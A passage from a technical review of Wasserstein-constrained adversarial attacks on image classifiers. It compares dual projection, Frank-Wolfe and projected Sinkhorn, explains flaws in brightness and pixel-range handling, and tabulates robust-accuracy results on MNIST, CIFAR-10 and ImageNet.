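Row two projects to $(0, 0.4)$ each time, because sending mass to the first pixel would add transport cost and lower the loss. The column sums of the final plan give the attacked image $(0.5, 0.5)$. Another step with the same gradient would not change this image, and no other image in the ball gives a higher loss under this gradient.

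On real images, the search rarely hits the budget exactly, so it needs a stopping rule. Wu and colleagues stop when the interval is narrower than 0.0001 or the transport cost is within 0.0001 of the budget. They recommend computing the final plan from the upper end of the interval, where the cost never exceeds the budget. Because pixel values are at most 1 and neighboring pixels are one unit apart, the initial upper limit is usually between 2 and 3. Fifteen halvings then narrow the interval enough, whatever the image.

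### Why alternating projections were too slow

Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, a general method for projecting onto the overlap of convex sets. Here one set holds the plans with correct row sums, and the other holds the tables that cost at most $\delta$. The row-by-row simplex projection handles the first set. For the second there is a formula:

$$\Pi - \frac{\max(\langle\Pi,C\rangle-\delta,\,0)}{\|C\|_F^2}\, C.$$

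The algorithm alternates between the two projections. Before each one, it subtracts the change that the same projection made in the previous round, because plain alternation would find a plan in the overlap but not necessarily the nearest one.

Each correction disturbs the other. In the two-pixel example, correcting the rows gives $(0.35, 0.25)$ and $(0, 0.4)$, which is over budget. Correcting for the budget then gives $(0.35, 0.175)$ and $(-0.075, 0.4)$, which meets the budget of 0.1 exactly but has the wrong row sums and a negative entry.

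Following the algebra through shows that a full round of Dykstra's algorithm is equivalent to a small change in the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda + \frac{\langle\Pi_\lambda,C\rangle-\delta}{\|C\|_F^2}\right).$$

So it climbs the same dual function as bisection, but with a fixed and very small step size. In the example, the dual variable goes from 0 to 0.075, 0.131 and 0.173, covering a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.3 each time. Progress can be far slower on real images, because the divisor $\|C\|_F^2$ includes every possible move, while the slope of $g$ depends only on the moves that carry mass, which may be few.

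Wu tested Dykstra's algorithm on a 100-by-100 plan. It took a few hundred rounds to reach a steady rate of convergence, which was still not fast. Each round takes about as much work as one bisection step, and 15 bisection steps are enough. Stopping Dykstra's algorithm early is not a good option because the unfinished plan still violates a constraint.

### Frank-Wolfe and its linear subproblem

The second attack avoids projection altogether. Frank-Wolfe, an optimization method from 1956, treats the loss as if it were linear with the current gradient, finds the best valid plan for that linear function, and moves part of the way there:

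$$\hat\Pi = \arg\min_{\Pi} \langle \Pi, H\rangle, \qquad \Pi^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^{(t)} + \eta_t\hat\Pi, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{t+1}.$$

Here $H$ is the gradient with its sign reversed, and the minimum runs over the plans that satisfy both constraints. The average of two valid plans is also valid, so the step needs no projection. Optimization papers call the routine that finds $\hat\Pi$ a linear minimization oracle (LMO).

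The subproblem is a matter of spending the budget well. Sending a unit of mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ raises the linearized loss by $\partial L/\partial z_j - \partial L/\partial z_i$ and costs $C_{ij}$. The best plan favors moves with a large gain for the distance. A general linear programming solver is too slow for this at image size, so Wu and colleagues again attach a price to transport. The dual problem is

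$$\max_{\lambda\ge0} \; -\lambda\delta + \sum_i x_i \min_j\big(H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij}\big).$$

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, each pixel sends all its mass to the destination where $H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij}$ is smallest. The dual is easy to maximize because it is a concave, piecewise linear function of $\lambda$ alone, but the maximizing $\lambda$ does not determine the plan.

In the two-pixel example, both rows of $H$ are $(0,-1)$, so the first row of $H+\lambda C$ is $(0,\lambda-1)$. When $\lambda<1$, the first pixel sends away all 0.6 of its mass, which is six times the budget, and when $\lambda>1$ it sends none. The dual rises with slope 0.5 up to $\lambda=1$ and falls with slope 0.1 after that, so its maximum is at $\lambda=1$. There the row is $(0,0)$, so moving any amount from 0 to 0.6 is equally good, and the row doesn't determine the correct amount, which is 0.1.

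Wu and colleagues considered using a further optimality condition, which requires the plan to use the whole budget whenever the budget's Lagrange multiplier is positive. In this example, the condition gives 0.1 immediately. But when many pixels are tied, it requires solving a linear system, which is poorly suited to graphics processors. Rounding errors are a worse problem. Wu and colleagues give a two-pixel case in which half the mass should move, but an arbitrarily small error in one row moves all of it, putting the resulting image outside the ball.

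Another solution is to mix the plans from either side of the tie. One sixth of the plan that moves 0.6, plus five sixths of the plan that moves nothing, moves exactly 0.1. In general, such a mixture meets the budget and approaches the optimum as the bisection interval narrows. Wu and colleagues smoothed the subproblem instead.

### What a little entropy does

The smoothed subproblem minimizes

$$\langle\Pi,H\rangle + \gamma\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

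under the same constraints, where $\gamma$ is the entropy weight. Each price now gives exactly one plan:

$$\Pi_{ij} = x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\lambda C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\lambda C_{ik})/\gamma}}.$$

This is a softmin, a smooth version of picking the smallest entry. When $\gamma$ is small, nearly all of a pixel's mass still goes to the best destination, unless other destinations are nearly as good, in which case the mass is split among them. Bisection finds the Lagrange multiplier as before, with a slightly different upper limit.

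In the example, the first pixel sends away

$$\frac{0.6}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\gamma}}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.1 makes the exponential equal to 5, so $\lambda = 1+\gamma\log 5 \approx 1+1.61\gamma$. With Wu and colleagues' setting of $\gamma=0.001$, $\lambda$ is about 1.0016. The second pixel sends back about $e^{-2000}$ of its mass, which is effectively zero. Since $\eta_1=1$, the first Frank-Wolfe iteration moves fully to the new plan and produces $(0.5,0.5)$, the same image as dual projection.

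The amount moved is still sensitive to the dual variable. After 15 halvings, the search interval is about 0.00006 wide. If the dual variable is too high by that much, the plan in the example leaves 5% of the budget unused. The same error in dual projection would change the mass moved by only 0.00003.

Newton's method would normally find the dual variable $\lambda$ faster than bisection, since the smoothed dual has a simple second derivative. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to converge. The smoothed function is still almost straight except close to the old corner. In the example, at $\lambda=0.9$, the slope is 0.5 and the curvature is around $10^{-41}$. A Newton step divides the slope by the curvature, so the next $\lambda$ would be on the order of $10^{40}$. Bisection avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of the slope.

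Projected Sinkhorn also uses an entropy term, which did great damage there. The main difference is that projected Sinkhorn weighs the entropy against the squared distance between two images, which becomes tiny when the gradient step is short, while Frank-Wolfe weighs it against the gradient. Wu and colleagues divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry at each iteration, so the largest absolute entry of $H$ is always 1, however little the image has changed.

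The transport penalty $\lambda$ also limits the spreading. If moving to a neighboring pixel brings no gain, the softmin sends it at most a fraction $e^{-\lambda/\gamma}$ of the mass. With $\gamma=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this fraction is $e^{-100}$. Spreading becomes noticeable when $\lambda$ falls to around $\gamma$, where transport is almost unpenalized.

Projected Sinkhorn also applies its error to the current image at every iteration, so the shrinkage compounds, while in Frank-Wolfe the entropy affects only the target plan. A slightly blurred target enters the average with weight $\eta_t$, and later iterations don't blur it again.

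A small entropy weight $\gamma$ does not slow Frank-Wolfe down. Bisection halves the interval at every step for any $\gamma$, and subtracting the largest exponent before computing the softmin prevents overflow. Wu and colleagues could use the same $\gamma=0.001$ on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Speed and tuning

All three methods have an outer loop that takes gradient steps and an inner loop that solves the projection or the linear subproblem. For an image with $n$ pixel values and transport limited to $k$-by-$k$ windows, the inner loops compare as follows.

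| | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank-Wolfe subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per inner iteration, full plan | $n^2$ | $n^2\log n$ | $n^2$ |
| Work per inner iteration, windows | $nk^2$ | $nk^2\log k$ | $nk^2$ |
| Known convergence rate | none | linear | linear |
| Average inner iterations in the attacks | 33 to 116 | 15 | 15 |
| Solution | approximate | exact | approximate |

A linear rate means that the error shrinks by a fixed factor each iteration, which is one half for bisection. The logarithm in the middle column comes from sorting each row.

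Despite the sorting, dual projection was faster in practice. On a P100 GPU, Wu and colleagues found that its inner iterations ran five to seven times as fast as projected Sinkhorn's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. The Frank-Wolfe subproblem was two to three times faster still. Together with the iteration counts, these ratios imply that one dual projection was roughly 25 to 45 times faster than one projected Sinkhorn projection at the original entropy setting on MNIST, and about 11 to 15 times faster on CIFAR-10.

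These figures depend on the hardware and the code. On an RTX 2080 Ti, an inner iteration of projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than one of dual projection on ImageNet, but the Frank-Wolfe subproblem was still at least twice as fast as either. The Lambert function takes less than a third of projected Sinkhorn's running time, so removing it would speed up the method by a factor of less than 1.5, and most of a fivefold gap must have other causes.

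Memory layout may be one of them. With 5-by-5 windows, Wu and colleagues store the plan as a dense table with 25 entries for each pixel, some of them dummies at the image border. Both of their solvers work row by row, and a graphics processor can handle the rows efficiently in parallel. Column sums are more awkward to compute in this layout, but the attack needs them only when it computes the image, not in the solvers.

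Hu and colleagues made projected Sinkhorn converge faster by starting each projection from the final multipliers of the previous PGD step. But the entropy error remains because the solver still solves the same smoothed problem.

In the outer loop, PGD with dual projection is slightly stronger than Frank-Wolfe but needs its step size tuned. Wu and colleagues tried step sizes of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a radius of 0.005. A step size of 0.01 reached the highest loss, while 0.001 converged very slowly and the two largest gave noisy progress. On MNIST they used 0.1. Frank-Wolfe used the fixed schedule $2/(t+1)$ in every experiment and made especially fast progress in the first iterations.

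A well-tuned PGD attack was usually slightly stronger than Frank-Wolfe. On the undefended models, robust accuracy was at most about four points lower under PGD. Wu and colleagues attributed this to PGD's exact projection and to their untuned Frank-Wolfe schedule. Frank-Wolfe also used less of the ball. On 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5, its average true distance before pixel values were corrected was 0.43, compared with 0.49 for PGD. Averaging could be part of the reason. If one target plan moves mass from pixel A to pixel B and a later one moves mass back, both moves count toward the distance computed from the average plan, although they partly cancel in the image.

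The stronger PGD version is the natural choice for a final evaluation, where the attack runs once. Adversarial training repeats the attack on every batch of images, so Wu and colleagues used the faster Frank-Wolfe version there. Their code, *fast wasserstein adversarial*, includes both attacks as well as projected Sinkhorn and the trained models, so others can rerun the comparison.

### Wasserstein attacks after 2020

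A later approach for images replaces the transport plan with a flow, which records only the mass moved between neighboring pixels. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* takes this representation from Levine and Feizi, who had used it for a provable defense. A flow assigns one number to each pair of adjacent pixels, positive for mass going one way and negative for the other. Mass moves farther by passing through a chain of adjacent pixels. An MNIST digit needs 1,512 numbers, compared with nearly 20,000 for a transport plan with 5-by-5 windows.

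In these coordinates, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest sum of absolute flows that turns one image into the other. The Wasserstein ball becomes an L1 ball with the extra condition that no pixel has negative mass. The two-pixel example has a single flow $f$, and the image is $(0.6-f,\;0.4+f)$. The gradient with respect to $f$ is 1, so a step of 0.5 gives $f=0.5$, and clipping to the budget gives $f=0.1$ and the image $(0.5,0.5)$. For larger images, the attack uses a standard convex solver to find the nearest valid flow.

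Flows also remove the window, so mass can cross the whole image if the budget allows it. But the method only works when transport cost is measured along rows and columns. A diagonal step counts as 2 instead of about 1.41, so a given radius permits less than it does in the attacks of Wu and colleagues. The paper compares the flow attack only with projected Sinkhorn, using at most 30 iterations per attack. The flow attack was much faster but needed larger perturbations. This does not establish that it improves on dual projection or Frank-Wolfe, though a solver built specially for flows might.

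For signals in one dimension, the Wasserstein distance needs no optimization at all. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of heart recordings using the formula

$$d_W(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i}(u_j-v_j)\Big|.$$

After each gradient step, their attack reduces this distance by gradient descent until the signal is within budget. They acknowledge that the result may not be the exact projection. Descending on the distance moves the signal toward the original without keeping it close to the point the gradient step reached. To help the search, they first clip the signal to an L∞ ball.

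Their results suggest that the search is still weak. The success rate on two of the data sets, ECG200 and ECGFiveDays, eventually fell as they enlarged the L∞ ball with the Wasserstein budget fixed. A larger L∞ ball only adds permitted signals, so a perfect optimizer could never do worse with it. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the projection failing to find a good solution in a larger space. An exact method was possible, because the inner sums in the formula are the flows between neighboring time steps. In those coordinates the Wasserstein ball is an L1 ball, and projecting onto an L1 ball requires little more than a sort.

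*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) attacks classifiers whose inputs are persistence diagrams, sets of points that summarize the shape of data. It uses a penalty instead, minimizing the Wasserstein distance between two diagrams minus a multiple of the classifier's loss. This method only requires the distance to be differentiable, but using a fixed multiple doesn't guarantee that the result stays within a chosen radius.

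Much other recent work with "Wasserstein" in its title bounds the shift of a whole data set, which gives its optimizers an easier problem. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) measures the change to each image with an ordinary Lp norm and limits an average over all images. To save time, its experiments pair each image with its own altered version instead of matching original and altered images with a transport solver, as a full projection would. The projection then only multiplies all the changes by a common factor. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also concerns attacks on the distribution of the data. None of this work moves pixel mass within an image, so its optimizers can't replace dual projection or Frank-Wolfe.

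The mathematics can still look familiar. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) looks for the smallest shift of a data set that gives chosen statistics $\Phi$ the average values $t$. With multipliers $\lambda$, each data point $y$ moves to a minimizer of

$$\|x-y\|^2 - \lambda^\top\Phi(x),$$

and the right multipliers are those for which the averages come out at $t$. As in dual projection, a few shared prices split one large problem into many small ones, with data points in place of the rows of a transport plan.

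## Keeping Wasserstein examples valid: brightness and pixel range

Dual projection and Frank-Wolfe reach parts of the Wasserstein ball that projected Sinkhorn did not, so it is more important to define exactly which images the ball contains. Hu and colleagues found two mistakes in the 2019 formulation. Its distance ignores brightness, and its attack clips pixel values in a way that can exceed the budget.

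### Dimming an image for free

Wong and colleagues scaled every image to a total mass of 1 before measuring distances. For color images, Hu and colleagues write the resulting distance as

$$W(x,z) = \sum_{c} d_W\!\left(\frac{x_c}{\|x_c\|_1},\, \frac{z_c}{\|z_c\|_1}\right),$$

where $c$ runs over the three color channels and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the total mass. Multiplying a whole image by a constant leaves every fraction unchanged, so the distance is zero however dark the image becomes.

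When Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of the MNIST test images by 30, the model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. A white pixel then has a value of about 0.033, or 8 to 9 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person might miss the digit too. But Hu and colleagues also show a digit that the model misclassifies at a third of its original brightness, which a person could still read easily.

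Other models have the same problem. With enough dimming, every image approaches solid black, and a network gives solid black a single label. Its accuracy therefore falls to the share of images whose correct label matches, about 10% on MNIST. Under the 2019 definition, hardly any network would be robust even at a radius of zero, unless it first rescaled the brightness of its inputs.

This doesn't affect the published results, however. Hu and colleagues point out that the original attack multiplied each projected image by the original image's total mass, so it never used the dimming that the definition allowed. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, also measured distance between normalized images for their provable defense. Their theorem is sound because it concerns images that already sum to 1, but it doesn't cover a network that receives dimmed images without rescaling.

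Hu and colleagues corrected the definition by writing the missing conditions into the threat set. Their constrained Wasserstein ball is

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon) = \{\, z \in [0,1]^n : W(x,z)\le\varepsilon,\;\; \|z\|_1 = \|x\|_1 \,\}.$$

As written, the mass condition still leaves a gap for color images because it fixes only the total across channels, while the distance normalizes each channel separately. An attacker could brighten the red channel and darken the other two to compensate, changing the tint without increasing the distance. Hu and colleagues' algorithm can't do this because it only moves mass within a channel, so each channel keeps its own total.

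One could also penalize changes in brightness instead of forbidding them. In *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Subramanyam argues that requiring equal mass is unnatural for images and that normalizing them loses information. His attack uses unbalanced optimal transport, which lets a plan's row and column sums differ from the two images and penalizes the mismatch. This seems a reasonable way to treat dimming, but it creates a different threat set, and Subramanyam says his distances are not comparable with the earlier ones. His attack broke the MNIST test set in 3.2 minutes, compared with 43 for the attack of Hu and colleagues, but the two attacks searched different threat sets. His formulation also has no upper limit on pixel values, so it doesn't address the pixel-range mistake.

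### How clipping breaks the budget

A transport plan can't produce negative pixel values, because each new value is a sum of nonnegative amounts of mass. But it can move enough mass into a pixel to push its value above 1, which is white. Wong and colleagues clipped such pixels back to 1, as Lp attacks do.

Clipping brings each pixel value closer to the original, and an Lp norm measures nothing else. The Wasserstein distance also depends on where the mass goes. Take three pixels in a row, $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$, with a total mass of 2 and a radius of 0.1. The attacker may move 0.2 units of mass by one pixel, and moves them from the first pixel to the middle one:

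$$(0.5,\,1,\,0.5) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.3,\,1.2,\,0.5) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.3,\,1,\,0.5).$$

The first arrow uses the budget exactly. The second is the clipping step, which leaves a mass of 1.8, so no transport plan connects the result to the original. We can still compute a distance by scaling both images to a mass of 1, which gives $(0.25, 0.5, 0.25)$ and about $(0.167, 0.556, 0.278)$. The distance between these is 0.111, or 11% over budget. Scaling the clipped image back up to a mass of 2 raises the middle pixel to 1.11, which is out of range again.

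The excess comes from the third pixel. The attack didn't change this pixel, but rescaling gives it some of the mass that clipping removed from the middle one. In a full-size image, rescaling spreads the clipped mass over every bright pixel, including distant ones, and moving mass farther adds more to the Wasserstein distance.

The original attack left so much of its budget unused that clipping rarely mattered. Wu and colleagues tested it on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5. The attacked images averaged a distance of 0.11, and at most 3.6% of an image's mass was above the pixel limit. That mass would have to move almost 11 pixels on average to use up the remaining 0.39, and the digits are only about 20 pixels tall.

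Dual projection leaves too little of the budget to correct pixels above the limit. Before any correction, one pixel reached a value of 4.12, and up to 15.8% of an image's mass was above the limit. Moving 15.8% of the mass by one pixel would use 0.158 of the budget, but only about 0.01 remained on average.

This is why the strengthened attack of Hu and colleagues, which kept the clipping, exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Fixing the search but not the clipping could have changed the accuracy figures from too high to too low.

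### A pixel cap inside the projection

Hu and colleagues put the pixel limit into the projection itself, in a method they call constrained Sinkhorn. In normalized units, a white pixel holds

$$r = \frac{1}{\|x\|_1},$$

with $\|x\|_1$ as the original image's mass before scaling. (The paper prints the mass of $w$, the image after the gradient step, but its text scales the result back by the mass of the original.) For a typical MNIST digit, with a mass of around 100, the cap is about 0.01. The projection then solves the same entropy-smoothed problem as before with the extra condition $z_j \le r$ for every pixel.

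Each cap brings a multiplier $\phi_j \ge 0$, so an MNIST digit now has 2,353 multipliers instead of 1,569. The transport plan keeps its form, and the image becomes

$$z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j + \phi_j}{\lambda}.$$

The updates for $\alpha$ and $\psi$ stay the same. For $\beta_j$ and $\phi_j$ there are two cases. If pixel $j$ ends below the cap, $\phi_j$ is zero and $\beta_j$ follows the old formula with the Lambert function. If the pixel reaches the cap, its final mass is known to be $r$, and the plan has to deliver exactly that. With $S_j = \sum_i e^{\alpha_i}e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$ as before, this gives

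$$\beta_j = \log r - \log S_j, \qquad \phi_j = \lambda(w_j - r) - \beta_j .$$

This is the ordinary column step of Sinkhorn's iteration, which applies whenever the target mass is known, so updating a capped pixel doesn't require the Lambert function. If $\phi_j$ is negative, the cap was unnecessary for that pixel and the uncapped formula applies instead.

The cap slowed convergence, so attacking the standard MNIST model on the whole test set took 78 minutes, compared with 34 for the original method. Reusing the multipliers from the previous PGD step cut this to 38 minutes, because consecutive projections start from nearby points and usually have similar multipliers.

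The cap raised the average radius the weak attack needed to cause an error by only about 4%, from 0.443 to 0.460. When Hu and colleagues kept the cap but also changed the gradient step and step size, the average radius fell to 0.135 with no increase in running time, making the valid attack much stronger than the earlier invalid one.

The other change concerns when to stop. The guarantee that projected Sinkhorn stays within budget only holds once the solver has converged. If it stops early, the plan may cost too much, and the image may not match the plan. Hu and colleagues therefore compute

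$$W_{\text{over}} = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\Pi_{ij} - \varepsilon, \qquad \Delta_1 = \Big|1 - \sum_j z_j\Big|,$$

and stop only when both are small. For attacks, the transport cost may exceed the budget by at most 1% of $\varepsilon$, and the total mass may be off by at most 0.01. For adversarial training they loosened both thresholds to 0.1 to save time, which is defensible because a training image doesn't have to measure anything.

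The mass threshold looks too loose for small radii, because it doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$. The smallest MNIST radius in their results is about 0.006, which lets the attacker move 0.6% of the mass by one pixel, while a tolerance of 0.01 lets 1% of the mass appear or vanish. The threshold also applies only to the total, so errors at individual pixels could cancel. A safer check is to compute the exact distance of the finished images with a linear-programming solver, as Wu and colleagues did for 100 digits.

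Hu and colleagues released a script, *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, that can run the attack with either projection. By default, it still clips after the constrained projection, but only small numerical violations should remain by then.

### Correcting the plan after the attack

Wu and colleagues left their attacks as they were and corrected the final plan afterwards. With $G$ as the plan that the attack returns, they solve

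$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\; \tfrac12\|\Pi-G\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf{1}=x,\;\; \Pi^\top\mathbf{1}\le\mathbf{1},\;\; \langle\Pi,C\rangle\le\delta .$$

The middle condition, the only new one, limits the mass each pixel may receive. Wu and colleagues call the problem a capacity constrained projection. A solution always exists because the plan that moves nothing satisfies all the conditions.

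The solver extends dual projection. It keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ on transport cost and adds a multiplier $\mu_j \ge 0$ for each receiving pixel. For given multipliers, the plan is again a projection of each row onto a simplex:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \max\big(G_{ij} - \lambda C_{ij} - \mu_j - \tau_i,\; 0\big),$$

with $\tau_i$ set so that row $i$ has the right sum. If pixel $j$ receives more than 1, the solver raises $\mu_j$, and the rows send less mass there.

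Bisection alone no longer suffices, because there is now one unknown multiplier per pixel, plus $\lambda$. The solver alternates between a bisection for $\lambda$ and 10 or 20 steps of accelerated gradient ascent on $\mu$. Wu reports that a few hundred rounds satisfy the pixel limit to about the third decimal place. With 15 bisection steps and 10 gradient steps per round, 200 rounds project every row 5,000 times, whereas dual projection does so 15 times. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend running the solver only once, at the end.

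In the test on 100 MNIST digits, the correction reduced the largest pixel value under dual projection from 4.12 to 1.00003. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.493 to 0.445, so the corrected images no longer used the whole budget.

The correction finds the valid plan nearest to the attack's plan without using the classifier, so it may miss the valid plan with the highest loss. Constrained Sinkhorn applies the cap at every step, so the search can move mass elsewhere when a pixel is full, but it still has the entropy error. Running the exact capped projection at every step would avoid both problems but take several hundred times as much computation as dual projection.

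### What validity costs the attacker

The table shows robust accuracy under PGD with dual projection, before and after the correction. All three models had ordinary training, and the ImageNet figures come from only 100 images.

| Data set and radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, uncorrected | Robust accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 42.6% | 63.4% |
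| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 94.8% | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 72.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 72.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |

The largest change is on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, where accuracy rises by almost 21 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the many white pixels in MNIST digits, which can't take any more mass. An attack that ignores the limit can still move mass onto them, but a valid attack has to move it to darker pixels.

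Part of each increase is genuine, because errors on invalid images no longer count against the model. The rest may come from the correction spoiling attacks in cases where a valid adversarial image existed. The table doesn't show how much each effect contributes. On ImageNet, the corrected accuracy falls only from 9% to 7% when the radius grows fivefold, which makes spoiled attacks a plausible explanation, though with 100 images that difference is just two images.

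Projected Sinkhorn had an advantage in this comparison. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct its images, so they let it ignore the pixel limit, and some pixels reached 1.47. Any error on such an image still counted as a success. Even so, the MNIST model kept 96.5% accuracy against it at a radius of 0.1, 33 points more than against dual projection, which produced valid images. Correcting projected Sinkhorn's images would probably have widened the gap.

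The correction can also make a model look much more robust than it is. Wu and colleagues applied it to Frank-Wolfe attacks on the MNIST model that Wong and colleagues had trained against projected Sinkhorn. As the radius grew from 0.1 to 0.5, accuracy fell from 0.8% to 0.0% without the correction but rose from 4.8% to 39.6% with it. True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius. PGD with the same correction reduced accuracy to 0.6% at a radius of 0.5, so nearly all of the 39.6% was due to the attack procedure. Wu and colleagues conclude that a better solution to the problem without the pixel limit doesn't always lead to a better solution with it.

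An evaluator can catch some of these failures with little extra work by keeping every valid adversarial example found at a smaller radius and counting it at all larger ones. For the Frank-Wolfe attack, this alone would have lowered the accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 39.6% to at most 4.8%.

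## How far reported Wasserstein robustness fell under stronger attacks

In 2020, two groups attacked the models that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. Measured robustness fell sharply in both studies. Hu and colleagues kept projected Sinkhorn, with a cap on pixel values, and changed the gradient step. Wu and colleagues used exact projection and Frank-Wolfe, and also attacked undefended models.

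### Larger steps in a better direction

At a radius of 100, in scaled units explained below, the defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 82% under the old attack to 20% under Hu and colleagues' attack. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 39%. Their attack takes larger steps and replaces the sign of the gradient with an L2 step, which keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time.

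| Model and attack | Radius 50 | Radius 100 | Radius 200 | Radius 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original attack | 100% | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| MNIST, larger step | 94% | 88% | 69% | 12% |
| MNIST, larger step and L2 direction | 68% | 39% | 8% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, original attack | 82% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, larger step | 70% | 55% | 23% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, larger step and L2 direction | 35% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

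(The 100% can't be a share of all test images, because the model labels only about 97% of unaltered digits correctly. Perhaps the attack started at a larger radius and so recorded no errors below it.)

At radius 100 on CIFAR-10, the larger step lowered reported robustness by 27 points, and switching to the L2 direction lowered it by another 35. On MNIST, the larger step removed 6 points and the new direction 49. At radius 500, the larger step alone caused almost all of the drop. The ablation does not include the L2 direction with the old step size, so the split might differ if the changes were made in the other order.

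The old step changed each pixel value by 0.1, which is about 0.1% of the total mass of an MNIST digit (around 100). The new step can change a pixel by 6% of the total mass. A CIFAR-10 photograph of medium brightness has a mass of roughly 1,500 across its three color channels, so the old step was less than 0.01% of its mass. That may be why the larger step helped more on CIFAR-10.

Hu and colleagues chose the L2 direction because work on Lp balls had shown that sign steps give weaker attacks. A more direct reason to use it is that the pixels in a Wasserstein ball share one budget, so the attack has to find the moves that raise the loss most. In an L∞ ball each pixel has its own budget, so pushing all of them equally hard doesn't weaken the attack.

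Suppose an attacker can move 0.1 units of mass by one pixel. Brightening pixel A raises the loss by 1 per unit of mass, and brightening any of 99 other pixels raises it by 0.01. Each has a neighbor that can give up mass without affecting the loss. A sign step treats all 100 pixels alike, so the projection divides the budget evenly and the loss rises by

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.099 \times 0.01 \approx 0.002 .$$

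If the L2 step is long enough, an exact projection puts the whole budget on pixel A, and the loss rises by 0.1, about 50 times as much as with the sign step. Repeating the sign step doesn't help while the signs stay the same.

### Converting the radii

For Wu and colleagues, a radius of 0.005 means moving half a percent of the mass by one pixel. Hu and colleagues multiply the radius by the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so their radius of 100 is

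$$100/784 \approx 0.128 .$$

CIFAR-10 radii are harder to convert. An image has 1,024 pixel positions but 3,072 pixel values, and the paper doesn't specify which number it uses, so a radius of 100 converts to either 0.098 or 0.033. The paper's formula also scales each color channel to a mass of 1 and adds the three distances, which makes the same movement count about three times as much as it does for Wu and colleagues. If the code follows the formula, the radius could be as small as 0.011 in Wu and colleagues' units. I would not compare the two papers' CIFAR-10 figures at matching radii.

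The comparison is safe for MNIST because its images have one channel. Wu and colleagues attacked the MNIST model released by Wong and colleagues, using exact projection and correcting the images to keep them valid, and measured 1.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.1. Accuracy can't be higher at the larger radius of 0.128. If both groups attacked the same copy of the model, then nearly all of the 39% accuracy that remained after the first re-evaluation also reflected errors that the attack had missed.

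The undefended MNIST model kept 63.4% accuracy at radius 0.1 under the same exact-projection attack. So training against projected Sinkhorn had made the model much easier to fool with this attack, even though it kept 95.0% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn. Wu and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the attack. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training did help. At radius 0.005, the defended model kept 42.2% accuracy under exact projection, compared with 3.4% for the undefended model. But the defended model's accuracy under projected Sinkhorn had been 81.5%.

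### Exact projection against undefended models

The next table gives the robust accuracy Wu and colleagues measured on models with ordinary training. "Published" and "tuned" refer to the entropy setting of projected Sinkhorn. ImageNet had no published setting, so its first column shows the weaker of the two settings that ran. The exact and Frank-Wolfe figures include the correction for pixel values.

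| Data set and radius | Projected Sinkhorn, published | Projected Sinkhorn, tuned | PGD, exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1% | numerical failure | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 68.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
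| ImageNet, 0.005 | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005, the attack with exact projection left accuracy 62 points lower than tuned projected Sinkhorn did. The two attacks also used different gradient steps, so the projection may not account for the whole gap. Projected Sinkhorn used the sign of the gradient, while the exact attack divided the gradient by its largest entry, which kept the relative sizes of the entries. The ablation by Hu and colleagues suggests that this difference alone can change accuracy by tens of points. The approximate projection does weaken the attack, because it pulls images toward the center of the ball, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap it caused. This matters little to an evaluator, because either weakness makes the attack miss errors.

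The ImageNet figures are less precise. Seven correct images out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. Several of the projected Sinkhorn figures aren't whole percentages, so they can't be based on exactly 100 images. Still, sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

### Training against the stronger attacks

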